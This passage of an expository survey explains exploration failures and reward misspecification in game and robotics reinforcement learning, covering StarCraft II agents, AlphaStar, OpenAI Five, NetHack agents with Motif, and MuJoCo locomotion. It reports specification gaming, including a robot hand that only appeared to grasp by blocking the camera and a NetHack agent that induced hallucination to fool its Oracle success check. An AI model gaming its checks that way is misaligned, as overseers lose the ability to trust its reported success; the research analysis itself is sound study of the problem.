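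OpenAI suggested letting the agent learn from human demonstrations. Almost all people try to finish the race, so an agent that imitates them would try too. But if the agent then trained on the game's score, it would have the same incentive to return to the lagoon. The StarCraft agents abandoned a winning strategy they had learned themselves, so an agent that starts with a good strategy won't necessarily keep it. A demonstration worked in Montezuma's Revenge because following it also led to a higher score.

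OpenAI also proposed training on many similar games so that the agent could infer a common-sense reward, such as one for finishing races. But it warned that if most racing games only lightly penalize driving off the road, the agent may treat doing so as harmless even where the stakes are higher.

The third proposal was to have people judge the agent's behaviour. OpenAI thought that even a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from circling, but did not report testing this. A person can easily see that the boat is not racing, but other failures are harder to spot. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned from human judgements of short video clips. It was supposed to grasp an object, but learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added visual cues to help the judges estimate depth,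 which solved that particular problem.

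## StarCraft II: mining without ever attacking

The StarCraft agents that kept damaging recovering shields fought small battles with armies their designers had given them. In a full game of StarCraft II, each player starts with a base and a few workers and must build an army. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player uses to make buildings and soldiers. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour, and a decision in the first minutes may not matter until the armies fight.

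Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) tested how far standard methods could get in *StarCraft II*. Their agents played on one map against the game's easiest built-in opponent, and a game unfinished after 30 minutes counted as a tie. The agents acted about three times a second, so a 30-minute game took around 5,000 decisions, each a choice among roughly 100 million possible commands.

The agents learned with A3C, a policy-gradient method that also learns value estimates and includes an entropy bonus. The team tried three neural networks. One came from earlier Atari agents, one preserved the layout of the screen to make it easier for the agent to choose where to click, and one added memory to the second. For each network, the team ran 100 experiments with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate. Each experiment lasted 600 million steps, or more than 100,000 games.

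No agent won a game. The team trained the agents with two different rewards, and the agents got stuck in a different way with each.

### A tie is better than a loss

With the first reward, an agent received 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and nothing during the game. The agents played as Terran, one of the game's three races. Terran buildings can fly, and the most successful agent learned to move its buildings out of the enemy's reach. The easy opponent then had trouble destroying them within 30 minutes, so the agent no longer lost constantly.

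The agent gains 1 point by moving from a loss to a tie and 1 more by moving from a tie to a win, but the second step is far harder. As with the chess agent's choice between a draw and a queen sacrifice, fighting is worth more than a tie only if the agent wins more than half the time, and this agent had never won.

Flying away also keeps the agent from practising how to win. To win, it has to gather resources, put up the right buildings, train soldiers and find every enemy building. A Terran building can't train soldiers while flying, so an agent that spends its games evading the enemy seldom practises even the early steps. This was an exploration failure, because winning was possible against this opponent and would have earned more under the same reward.

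Designers could remove the incentive by scoring a tie as −1 too. But this would turn the local optimum into a plateau, because an agent that never wins would receive −1 whatever it did and would have nothing to learn from.

### Keeping the first workers busy

The second reward was the change in the game's own score. This score adds up the player's unspent resources, its upgrades, and the value of its living units and buildings, including those under construction. Mining raises the score and losing units or buildings lowers it. Spending leaves it unchanged, because a new worker adds as much to the score as it cost.

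Most agents trained on the score kept their first workers mining and built nothing. Vinyals and colleagues describe these as trivial strategies that avoid distracting the workers. To score higher, an agent has to select its base, order a new worker and send that worker to the minerals once it appears. None of these steps raises the score immediately, and a wrong command can stop other workers from mining.

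Some invented numbers show how this discourages building. Suppose each worker mines 1 mineral per second. A failed attempt to add a worker stops one miner for 20 seconds, while a successful attempt adds a worker who mines for the next 10 minutes. Without discounting, failure loses 20 minerals and success gains 600, so trying is worthwhile if it succeeds more than about 3% of the time. Now suppose γ is 0.99 per step, with three steps per second, and the new worker starts after 40 steps. Success then gains about 22 and failure loses about 15, so the attempt has to succeed about 40% of the time, far more often than an untrained agent does.

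The team also built short practice games, and two of them show how much the agents were missing. One rewarded the agent for the total resources it collected within a time limit, and the other for the number of marines (basic soldiers) it trained. The table gives average scores for each trained network with its best settings.

| Player | Resources collected | Marines trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 12 | below 1 |
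| Best of many untrained networks | 2,318 | 8 |
| Atari network | 3,356 | below 1 |
| Network that keeps the screen layout | 3,978 | 3 |
| Same network with memory | 3,351 | 6 |
| DeepMind game tester, a novice | 6,880 | 138 |
| Professional-level player | 7,566 | 133 |

In the resource game, only the best agent learned to make more workers and set them mining, and it still collected little more than half as much as the professional. The Atari network and the network with memory scored within 5 points of each other, as one would expect if both only kept the first workers busy. The reward was for collecting resources, so the professional's score shows that a much better strategy existed under that reward.

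The marine game required a longer sequence of building workers, supplies, a barracks and then marines. The team had removed most unnecessary commands, but the trained agents still did no better than the best of many networks with random weights. The team had let each random network play 20 games and kept the one with the highest average score. This method tests whole policies instead of varying one action at a time, so a policy that happens to repeat a useful sequence immediately stands out by its score.

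In the full game, a larger economy would still not have meant winning. The score contains no reward for destroying the enemy, and victory ends the game, which stops the income from mining. An agent that maximised the score might build a huge economy, keep enough soldiers to protect it and leave one enemy building standing until time ran out. The agents that only mined therefore failed to find the best strategy for a reward that was itself misspecified. Better exploration would have increased their income but might not have led them to attack.

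### Ready-made actions

*TSTARBOTS* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) went back to the reward for winning, tying or losing and instead shortened the search with 165 hand-written *macro actions*, each of which carries out a whole task. To put up a particular building, for example, the program checks that the player meets the requirements, picks a random worker, finds a valid place and gives the order. The learning agent, TStarBot1, only decides when to put up that building.

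The macro actions included 100 ways of sending soldiers from one area of the map to another, but the team kept only three of these for training. The agent chose one macro action about every two seconds, so a game took 300 to 1,200 decisions. It trained against built-in opponents of six strengths, from the weakest to the strongest, which has extra resources and can see the whole map.

An agent that picked macro actions at random scored 13.3% against the weakest opponent, with a tie counting as half a win, and zero against all the others. An untrained agent could therefore win or tie some games against the weakest opponent, so it had rewards to learn from straight away. Trained with PPO, TStarBot1 won at least 75% of its games against the second-weakest opponent after about 60,000 games, and against the strongest after about seven million. In the final test, it won every game against the four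 weakest opponents and 81% against the strongest.

The 2017 agents had played more than 100,000 games without a win, so lack of practice doesn't explain their failure against the easy opponent. But besides adding macro actions, Sun and colleagues changed the race, how the agent controlled its units, how often it made decisions and the range of opponents. They did not train an agent without the macro actions, so their results can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

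TStarBot1 then learned to attack very early in many games with large numbers of zerglings, a fast unit that takes few resources to build. This strategy beat all the built-in opponents, but people who noticed it beat the agent consistently. Against experienced amateurs, the agent won 2 of 11 games. Sun and colleagues suggest that the built-in opponents were too predictable and that simple exploration rarely reached the advanced units, which require a long series of buildings and upgrades. The early attack was close to the best strategy against the opponents in training, so even with more exploration, the agent would have gained little extra reward by changing its strategy against them.

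### Learning from people's games

The 2017 work had already suggested another solution, which was to imitate human players. Vinyals and colleagues trained a network, without any reward, to predict what people did next in 800,000 recorded games. When this network played the full game with all commands available, it trained more soldiers than any of the reinforcement learners had in the simplified marine game, because the people it imitated build armies.

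DeepMind's AlphaStar combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why they expected ordinary exploration to fail. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground troops. If it builds aircraft instead, it will at first use them badly and lose more often. To find out that aircraft can be better, it would have to build and skilfully control them over thousands of steps, which it is very unlikely to do by chance.

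AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players, and then 16,000 wins by much stronger ones. At this point it had never trained on a reward for winning, but it already ranked above 84% of human players. It then trained with the same reward of 1, 0 or −1 as in 2017, without discounting. Two further uses of human data kept it from losing what it had learned:

- The agent paid a penalty when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating policy.
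- In some games, it earned extra reward for following a randomly chosen human strategy. The program compared the first 20 units and buildings the agent made with those in a human game, and counted the changes needed to turn one list into the other. It also compared which units, buildings and upgrades appeared over the whole game.

With the second reward, an agent could earn something for building aircraft in the human order even if it then lost, which encouraged it to keep trying aircraft until it could use them well. Like Agent57, AlphaStar learned a separate value estimate for each of its rewards. Each type of extra reward was active only a quarter of the time, so the agent still got plenty of practice at simply winning.

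Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each use of human data helped. In their rating system, a program that never acts has a rating of 0, the weakest built-in opponent has 418 and a stronger one called Elite has 603.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
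| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent stayed well below the weakest built-in opponent, as the 2017 agents had. When it started as a good imitator of human play and then trained only for wins, it gained just 84 points. The penalty added 380 more. Human games therefore helped most when they continued to influence the agent during training, rather than only giving it a good starting point.

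These tests used one map, one pairing of races and ten billion steps, which take a little over two days at AlphaStar's processing speed. The full agents trained for 44 days, so an agent without human data might have improved with more time. Each row of the table also builds on the row above, so the table doesn't show how well the penalty or the human strategies would have worked alone.

### A league of opponents

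Imitation doesn't solve TStarBot1's problem, since an agent may still settle on a strategy that beats only the opponents it has trained against. An agent that plays against copies of itself faces opponents that improve as it does, but it can keep returning to the same strategies. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the agent may switch from one to the next forever.

AlphaStar therefore trained in a *league*, a growing collection of current agents and saved earlier versions. Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every player in the league. Three *main exploiters* played against the main agents to find their weaknesses. Six *league exploiters* trained to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. By the end, the league held almost 900 players.

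A main agent played about a third of its games against current agents. In most of the others, it was more likely to meet opponents that often beat it. If agent A beats opponent B with probability x, the program gives B a weight of

$$f(x) = (1-x)^{p}$$

and picks opponents in proportion to their weights. With p = 2, an opponent that A beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, one that it beats half the time has 0.25 and one that it beats 10% of the time has 0.81. If these were the only three, A would play about three quarters of its games against the last. An unusual strategy that defeats A can't disappear among hundreds of easy wins.

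Whether a policy is a local optimum depends on its opponents. Once an exploiter learns to counter an early attack, that attack earns less reward, and the main agent may gain by switching to a strategy it previously had no reason to try. In the ratings above, adding main exploiters raised the main agents from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised them to 1,824. Agents that played only against their current selves also had a high rating, but they more often forgot how to beat earlier versions.

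The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players. As DeepMind (2019) points out, the league started only with agents that had learned by imitating human players. Exploiters also sometimes returned to the imitating policy, so the search for new strategies kept restarting from human play. The tests show what the league added to human data, but not that a league could replace it.

### Dota 2: rewards on the way to a win

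In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) used almost no human data to train OpenAI Five, which plays a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's main building. A game takes about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions for each hero. The agents learned with PPO, mostly by playing against themselves.

The team wrote a detailed reward at the start of the project, based on what players generally consider good, and changed it little afterwards. Some of its parts were:

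| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 for every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 for every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 for every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 for the hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 for the hero who dies |

With these numbers, a barracks earns more reward than a win. The reward resembles potential-based shaping but, as Berner and colleagues note, lacks that method's guarantees. In principle, the agents could have learned to collect gold instead of winning.

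Other parts of the design made this less attractive. The program subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's own, so a hero gained nothing from gold if its enemies collected just as much. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

$$0.6^{\,T/10}$$

where T is the number of minutes since the start. After 30 minutes, the factor is 0.216, so a barracks is worth about 1.3 and a win is still worth 5. The team introduced the factor for a different reason: heroes become so powerful late in the game that the late rewards would otherwise have dominated learning.

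Discounting penalized delay. By the end of training, a reward lost about 7% of its value for each minute it was delayed, so putting off a win by one minute reduced its value by about 0.34. At minute 30, a hero that earned 100 gold per minute more than its enemies would gain only 0.13 by waiting another minute. Waiting would increase its total reward only if its lead exceeded about 265 gold per minute. The agents did finish their games, beating the world champions 2–0 and winning 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although this includes many that people abandoned.

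Sharing rewards posed another problem. If every hero receives the team's average, it can hardly tell whether its own actions helped. If each keeps its own reward, it has little reason to help the others. The program therefore gave each hero a mixture:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here ρᵢ is the hero's own reward, ρ̄ is the team's average and τ is the *team spirit*. The researchers raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, so the heroes learned to fight before they learned to prioritize the team.

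The scale of training was also unusual. It took 180 days spread over ten months, used up to 1,536 graphics processors to update the network and drew on one to three million time steps for each update. Early on, the agents preferred large fights to gathering resources. This brought quick wins but left them unable to recover if they fell behind. Later they learned to avoid fights and collect resources when they were losing. The team also lengthened the agents' time horizon during training. In a separate test, raising a skilled agent's horizon from 3 minutes to between 6 and 12 minutes made it win more often.

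Throughout training, the team left some decisions to hand-written rules, which bought items, chose which abilities to improve and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. When the team handed such a decision over to the agent, the agent sometimes quickly learned never to use the new action, because the action helped only in rare circumstances and the agent used it badly at first. The team therefore introduced new actions in a small share of games and slowly raised that share to 100%. If the agent's skill dropped, they went back and tried again more slowly.

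### What the tests can separate

| System | Main aids | Test without them |
|---|---|---|
| TStarBot1 | Macro actions, opponents of mixed strength | None |
| AlphaStar | Human games, rewards for human strategies, league | Separate steps, on one map with one pairing of races |
| OpenAI Five | Shaped rewards, hand-written rules, very large scale | Shaped rewards only, at a small scale |

Berner and colleagues trained a smaller version of OpenAI Five with a reward based only on winning or losing. On a scale where random play is rated 0 and a gap of 8.3 means winning about 80% of games, it reached 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. The agent learned much more slowly than with shaped rewards and played the early game less well, but it learned to coordinate fights near the end. This surprised the team, who had considered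 shaped rewards important for successful training.

The test also lengthened the time horizon from 3 minutes to an hour, because a reward at the end of a long game would otherwise have had almost no value at the start. It therefore compares two whole set-ups rather than the rewards alone. It kept the hand-written rules, and it doesn't show whether the agent could have reached a champion's level without shaped rewards.

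AlphaStar's test without human data also relied on wins and losses in games between learning agents, yet that agent never reached the level of the weakest built-in opponent. The games themselves may explain part of the difference. In self-play, one side earns a reward whenever a game has a winner, however badly both sides play. In Dota 2, both teams have a constant stream of small computer-controlled units that march on the enemy base, so even a game between beginners moves towards an end. In StarCraft II, nobody attacks until a player has built an army and sent it out, so two untrained agents may tie repeatedly and learn nothing. The two results can't confirm this explanation, because the agents also differed in their learning algorithms, networks and amount of training.

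## NetHack: scoring points near the surface

Human games and shaped rewards helped agents master StarCraft II and Dota 2, but neither has produced an agent that wins NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that a player wins by descending through more than 50 randomly generated levels, retrieving an amulet, leaving the dungeon the way they came and then surviving five difficult final levels. Players call winning *ascension*. Death is permanent, and the next game starts in a new dungeon. People often need years to win for the first time, even with written guides.

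An agent rewarded only for winning NetHack would stay on a plateau because, as Dharna and colleagues explain, wins are too rare to provide a usable signal. Researchers have usually trained agents on changes in the game's score instead. According to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), the score depends on how deep the player has gone, the enemies killed, the gold collected and what the player has learned about objects, among other things.

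### The 2021 challenge

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition to build a program that could win NetHack. It drew 483 entrants and 631 submissions in 144 days. The organisers ranked programs by number of wins, then median score, then mean score. In the final phase, each submission played 4,096 games with varying characters.

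No program won a game, so the median score decided the ranking. The winner's median was about 5,300, just above what players consider a beginner's score. Hand-written programs took the top three places, and the winner had almost three times the median of the best entry that used a neural network.

In a sample of 20,000 games that people won, the average score was 6.98 million, more than 1,300 times the winning program's median. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, put the length of a typical winning game at 10,000 to 100,000 turns. A person who wins therefore averages roughly 70 to 700 points per turn, and at that rate would match the program's median score in 8 to 76 turns. Staying near the surface is therefore far from the best strategy even for a player who only wants points.

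Maximising the score can still conflict with winning. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, a 2026 proposal for changing how agents play the game, points out that new enemies keep appearing on every level. A player who could survive indefinitely would gain unlimited points by killing them, so an agent that maximised its score would never win.

Discounting makes this conflict much worse. Suppose a win brings all 6.98 million points at once after 10,000 steps. At γ = 0.999, which Matthews and colleagues used as their standard setting, the win is worth about 315 points at the start of the game, while killing weak monsters for 1 point per step forever is worth 1,000. At γ = 0.9995, the win is worth about 47,000 and the killing only 2,000. But if the win takes 100,000 steps, it is worth almost nothing at either setting. Real winners also collect points along the way, so this comparison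 exaggerates the problem, but it shows why an agent might ignore the end of the game.

### Why a weak character stays upstairs

Deeper levels have more dangerous monsters, and some characters start out much weaker than others. Hambro and colleagues found that Valkyries and Samurai usually scored well, while Tourists, Healers and Wizards did badly.

A weak character might score more by staying where it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it earns 1 point per turn on the first level and has a 0.1% chance of dying each turn. It survives for about 1,000 turns on average and earns about 1,000 points. On the fifth level, it earns 3 points per turn but has a 1% chance of dying each turn, so it can expect only about 300 points. Going down becomes worthwhile once the risk on the fifth level falls below 0.3%. As in the corridor, the agent must give up the safer reward to practise the skill it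 needs.

Food limits how many points the character can earn by staying on the first level. If the character starves after 1,500 turns, staying is worth about 780 points, which is still more than going down is worth. But even a perfect fighter could earn at most 1,500 points there.

Hambro and colleagues think that keeping agents on the top levels probably contributed to the many deaths from hunger, since an agent can easily run out of food if it doesn't explore. But their figures show no clear difference between agents that stayed near the surface and those that didn't. The two neural entries that seemed to stay on the first level fainted from hunger in 29% and 40% of their games, compared with 34% for the neural entry ranked between them. The winning hand-written program fainted in 93% of its games, perhaps partly because its last resort was to wait until it was fainting and then pray for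 help.

Ranking entries by median score gave designers a further reason to be cautious. Suppose one program scores 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 in five games, while a bolder one scores 200, 300, 400, 10,000 and 30,000. The competition would rank the cautious program first because its median is 1,100 against 400. But the bold program averages 8,180 points per game, so reinforcement learning, which maximises average return, should favour its strategy. Some entries quit games after reaching a certain score to save time. The best neural entry ended 46% of its games by quitting.

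### Who decided to stay near the surface

Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in the challenge learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters there. Hambro and colleagues, who ran the challenge, instead describe an "intentional restriction" of agents to the top of the dungeon, which suggests that the teams chose this strategy for their agents.

The available information about the entries mostly supports the organisers. The three best programs were hand-written and did no learning. The best neural entry, by a team called RAPH, used a network only for fighting. Hand-written rules controlled exploration, eating and the use of items, so those rules must have determined whether the character took the stairs.

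The third-placed neural entry also seemed to stay on the first level. Its team trained it from scratch with reinforcement learning, according to *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023). The organisers do not report whether the team prevented the agent from going down or the agent learned to stay.

A later experiment with the same team's published code produced the opposite behaviour. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found that an agent trained only on the score went down greedily before it was strong enough to face the monsters, because it earned points for each new level and for the gold it found there. The challenge may have encouraged more caution than this experiment, since it made every program play weak characters as well as strong ones.

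*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* also says that many score-maximising agents stay on easy levels, but gives no count. Some trained agents may well have learned to do this, but the clearest evidence from the challenge concerns restrictions that people built into their programs.

### A reward from a language model's preferences

The agent that rushed downstairs had also settled for nearby points. Klissarov and colleagues showed this by training another agent without using the score, which still scored higher than the agent trained on it. The agent that rushed downstairs had therefore not explored enough to find a higher-scoring strategy.

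Their method, Motif, gets its reward from a language model's judgement of short messages that appear on the screen, such as one reporting that a door has opened:

1. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compares pairs of messages from recorded games and picks the one that suggests better play. It can also decline to choose.
2. A smaller network learns to give each message m a number r(m), with higher numbers for messages the language model prefers.
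3. An agent trains with PPO on these numbers, either alone or added to the game's own reward.

The program ignores messages with low numbers and reduces the reward for messages that keep appearing:

$$r_{\text{Motif}}(m) = \frac{r(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}}$$

Here N(m) is the number of times message m has appeared in the current game, and β controls how quickly the reward for it shrinks. As with the counting bonus in the Atari games, the agent gains little from repeating the same event, unlike the boat in CoastRunners.

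The agent trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer than the one trained on the score. An agent trained on both rewards scored highest of the three. It learned to fight well and then used that skill to go deeper, but it did not live as long as the agent trained only on Motif's reward.

Motif also helped when rewards were sparse. In two tasks, the agent earned a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level. Agents trained on this reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents with a bonus from random network distillation. Motif's agents made significant progress because the language model ranked messages that suggested exploration and discovery above others.

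### Hallucinating the goal

In a harder task, the agent had to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues report that Motif's agent succeeded in about 30% of games (Dharna and colleagues give 40%). But when the researchers watched it play, they saw it almost never left the first level.

The agent waited, often for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate its corpse, which made the character hallucinate. During a hallucination, monsters appear as other creatures from the game. The agent then found another monster and stayed near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. If the character survived long enough, the monster looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success then detected an Oracle beside the agent and gave the reward.

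This agent stayed near the surface for a different reason than the weak character above. Its plan took thousands of turns and required it to eat a particular corpse and leave a dangerous monster alone, so it had not settled for small, immediate rewards. The written reward was misspecified because it counted a hallucinated Oracle as the Oracle. Agents trained without Motif's reward did not find this flaw. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers suspected Motif's better exploration had exposed it.

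Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because each reward led to reasonable behaviour by itself, but the combination did not. However, the Oracle reward was already flawed, and an agent that never earns it cannot reveal the flaw.

The result also depended on the wording of the language model's prompt. With a different wording that meant nearly the same thing, the agent learned to go down and look for the real Oracle. In a separate test, Klissarov and colleagues stopped counting successes that occurred while the agent was hallucinating. The agent still performed well, but it succeeded less often.

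### Imitating the best program

*NetHack is Hard to Hack* trained networks to imitate recorded play, an approach that had worked for AlphaStar, but used recordings of the program that won the 2021 challenge instead of recordings of people. The best network's median score was 127% higher than that of earlier neural agents when training used only recordings, and 25% higher when agents could also learn by playing. The network still scored well below the program it imitated, and scaling up the training was not enough to close the gap.

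### Rewarding the agent for seeing more of the dungeon

*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* proposes replacing the score with a reward called *scout*, which the agent earns each time it sees a new tile. Each level has a finite number of tiles, so an agent can't earn unlimited reward there. In theory, an agent that maximises this reward will explore the whole dungeon and reach the final level, where a fixed bonus could encourage it to win. In practice, agents trained on scout went significantly deeper and did not linger on the early levels.

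In the second half of the game, though, the player has taken the amulet and must climb back through familiar levels. An agent that has already explored them thoroughly earns almost nothing from scout until it reaches the new levels at the end.

Agents have had trouble going back up even in the early game. Matthews and colleagues trained agents on the scout task for 40 billion steps. A standard PPO agent entered the Gnomish Mines, a side branch whose entrance lies between levels 2 and 4, in fewer than half of its games. It had probably learned to always go down, so it never went back up if it missed the entrance.

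Giving an agent several kinds of behaviour to choose from can help. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) divided the work between a controller and several lower-level policies, each trained on its own reward. The controller picks a policy and decides how many steps to follow it. After 30 billion frames, this agent clearly beat agents without such a division.

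Matthews and colleagues let the controller mix the rewards as well, by setting a weight for each of five: seeing new tiles, going up a level, getting better armour, eating and gaining experience. The lower-level policy tries to maximise the weighted sum, and the controller can change the weights during the game. It might give more weight to eating when the character is hungry, and to going up a level when the character needs to escape.

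This agent learned more slowly at first but overtook the others after about 5 billion steps. It was the only one that often reached both the Mines and the Oracle. It also found Sokoban, a branch entered by a staircase going up, about twice as often as the next best agent.

Matthews and colleagues conclude that the controller helped by improving exploration, rather than mainly by planning further ahead. The standard PPO agent improved as its discount factor rose to 0.9995, then did much worse at higher values, probably because its estimates of the return became too variable. The agent with a controller did about equally well across a wide range of discount factors. Even when the controller's factor was close to 0.99, it beat the standard agent at 0.9995.

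### Measuring progress by depth and experience

Hambro and colleagues suggested that future competitions record the player's achievements, so that an agent could not rank highly just by collecting points near the surface. Counting how often an agent reaches the Mines, the Oracle or Sokoban is one way to measure achievements.

BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, measures progress differently. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* explains that BALROG takes the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level an agent reached, and converts each into the chance that a human player at that point would go on to win. A new character on the first level has made 0% progress, and a winner has made 100%.

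This measure gives no credit for killing weak monsters once they stop raising the character's level. But it can give too much credit to an agent that runs down the stairs and dies immediately. People who reach deep levels have usually prepared for them, so they have a better chance of winning than that agent does. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* describes the measure as useful for comparing agents but too sparse to train them on.

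Agents based on language models can start with general knowledge of NetHack, and designers can describe good play to them. *PRO-LONG* (2026), for instance, instructs the model to survive, gain experience and equipment, and go down "when prepared". This advice addresses two mistakes, never leaving the first level and going down too early.

This knowledge has not been enough to win the game. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* lists leading language models, large-scale reinforcement learning, imitation learning and hand-written programs as approaches that struggle to get past the earliest stages. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page still describes a hand-written program as the best agent. In April 2026, Matthews and colleagues knew of no winners other than humans. They compared their own agents using places that are all in roughly the first ten of the game's more than 50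 levels.

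## Simulated bodies and mazes: standing still, sliding and walking into dead ends

A weak NetHack character can score more by staying on the first level than by going down before it can fight. A simulated robot learning to walk has a similar reason to stand still, because moving makes it more likely to fall. At each step, its policy sets a force for every motor, usually by drawing it at random around a preferred value. The agent learns both the preferred value and how widely the draws vary.

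### Earning reward for staying upright

The hopper, a one-legged robot, and the humanoid are standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In the usual version, the hopper's reward at each step is

$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\sum_i a_i^2$$

where v is its forward speed in metres per second and the aᵢ are the motor commands. The episode ends when the hopper falls or after 1,000 steps. The humanoid's reward has the same form with larger numbers, 5 + 1.25v − 0.1Σaᵢ², and a further penalty for hitting the ground hard.

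The constant 1 or 5 is a *survival bonus*, which discourages the agent from throwing itself forward to gain some easy distance. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give an example of this kind of deceptive reward, in which a two-legged robot rewarded for distance may learn to fall as far as possible instead of walking. But the bonus also lets the robot collect reward without moving.

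Suppose a hopper moves at speed v and falls with probability p at each step. Ignoring effort and the time limit, its expected return is

$$V = \frac{1+v}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

Standing still without falling is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. Hopping at 1 metre per second is worth more only if the robot falls less than about once in 100 steps, or once in 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. At the same speed and γ = 0.99, the humanoid has to fall less than about once in 400 steps, because most of its reward comes from the bonus. An agent that has just started learning falls much more often, so practising lowers its reward.

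Standing still is nevertheless a trap under these rewards, because moving can earn more. The hopper has three motors with commands between −1 and 1, so even maximum effort reduces the reward by only 0.003 per step, and a safe hop at any speed above 3 millimetres per second earns more than standing. The humanoid's 17 motors reduce the reward by at most 0.27 per step, which a speed of 0.22 metres per second would offset if the humanoid didn't hit the ground too hard.

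Trained agents have also scored higher than they would by standing still. In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Conti, Madhavan and colleagues used a slightly modified humanoid task that rewarded movement in any direction. Agents trained only on the reward reached a median score of 8,098.5, while standing through 1,000 steps earns a survival bonus of 5,000.

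A larger effort penalty could make standing the best policy. Suppose hopping at 1 metre per second requires commands whose squares add up to 1.5 per step. If the designer raised the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 1, hopping would earn 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 per step and standing would earn 1. Even with more exploration, the robot would then learn to stand still.

### A cheetah on its back

The half-cheetah is a flat, two-legged runner with six motors. Its usual reward is

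$$r = v - 0.1\sum_i a_i^2$$

The simulated cheetah gets no survival bonus, and its episode continues after a fall. If it tips over while trying to move, it can therefore keep earning reward by kicking itself along on its back. Some agents learn to do this in every episode.

Suppose a simulated cheetah can slide at 3 metres per second but can run at only 1. For the same effort, sliding earns three times as much reward. With enough practice the agent could run at 8 metres per second and earn far more, but until its running speed reaches 3, every attempt to run earns less than sliding. As in the corridor, the agent has to become fairly good at the better strategy before it has a reason to choose it.

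The reward depends on the cheetah's speed and effort but not its posture, so sliding is a trap only if another way of moving earns more reward. Good agents average more than 10 metres per second, so an agent that learns a slow slide has missed a better strategy. But if an agent moved even faster on its back, that would be the best policy under this reward. A designer who wants the cheetah to run on its feet has to build that into the reward or the rules for ending an episode.

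### A car that learns not to move

In continuous mountain car, a car starts in a valley and has to reach a flag at the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must roll back and forth to build up speed. The car receives

$$r = -0.1\,a^2 + 100\,\mathbb{1}[\text{flag reached}]$$

where a is the engine force, between −1 and 1, and the last term is 100 on the step when the car reaches the flag. An episode lasts at most 999 steps.

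Parking in the valley earns zero. A car that used full force for 200 steps and then reached the flag would earn 100 − 20 = 80, so parking is a trap when rewards are not discounted. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the same drive is worth about 4.9, which is still better than parking. At γ = 0.98 it is worth about −3.1, so parking is better unless the car can reach the flag faster or with less force.

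The effort cost also discourages exploration directly. Suppose the policy draws each force from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Ignoring the limits on the force, the expected cost per step is

$$0.1\,\mathbb{E}[a^2] = 0.1\,(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

Until the car reaches the flag, this penalty is the only thing the agent can learn from. The agent reduces it by lowering both μ and σ, so it pushes less hard and varies its actions less. After training, it may be less likely to reach the flag than before.

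An entropy bonus can keep some of the variation. If the bonus has a weight of β at each step, the two effects balance at σ = √(5β), or about 0.22 for β = 0.01. But the car needs to push in the same direction for many steps in a row, and independent random pushes mostly cancel out.

A reward for getting closer to the flag would be deceptive, because the car first has to back up the opposite slope. An agent that followed this reward step by step would press against the hill and stay as close to the flag as its engine allowed.

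### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for approaching the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, it rode in circles. If d is the distance to the goal and k is the reward per metre of progress, a reward of this kind is

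$$r_t = k\,\max(0,\; d_t - d_{t+1})$$

The bicycle collects reward on the half of each lap that brings it closer to the goal and loses nothing on the other half. On a circle of radius R, each lap is 2πR long and brings the bicycle 2R closer, then takes it 2R further away. With k = 1, it earns an average of 1/π, or about 0.32, per metre for as long as it keeps riding.

Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the bicycle covers one metre per step. The table leaves out any reward for arriving.

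| Discount factor | Riding straight to the goal | Circling without end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 632 | 318 |
| 0.9999 | 952 | 3,183 |

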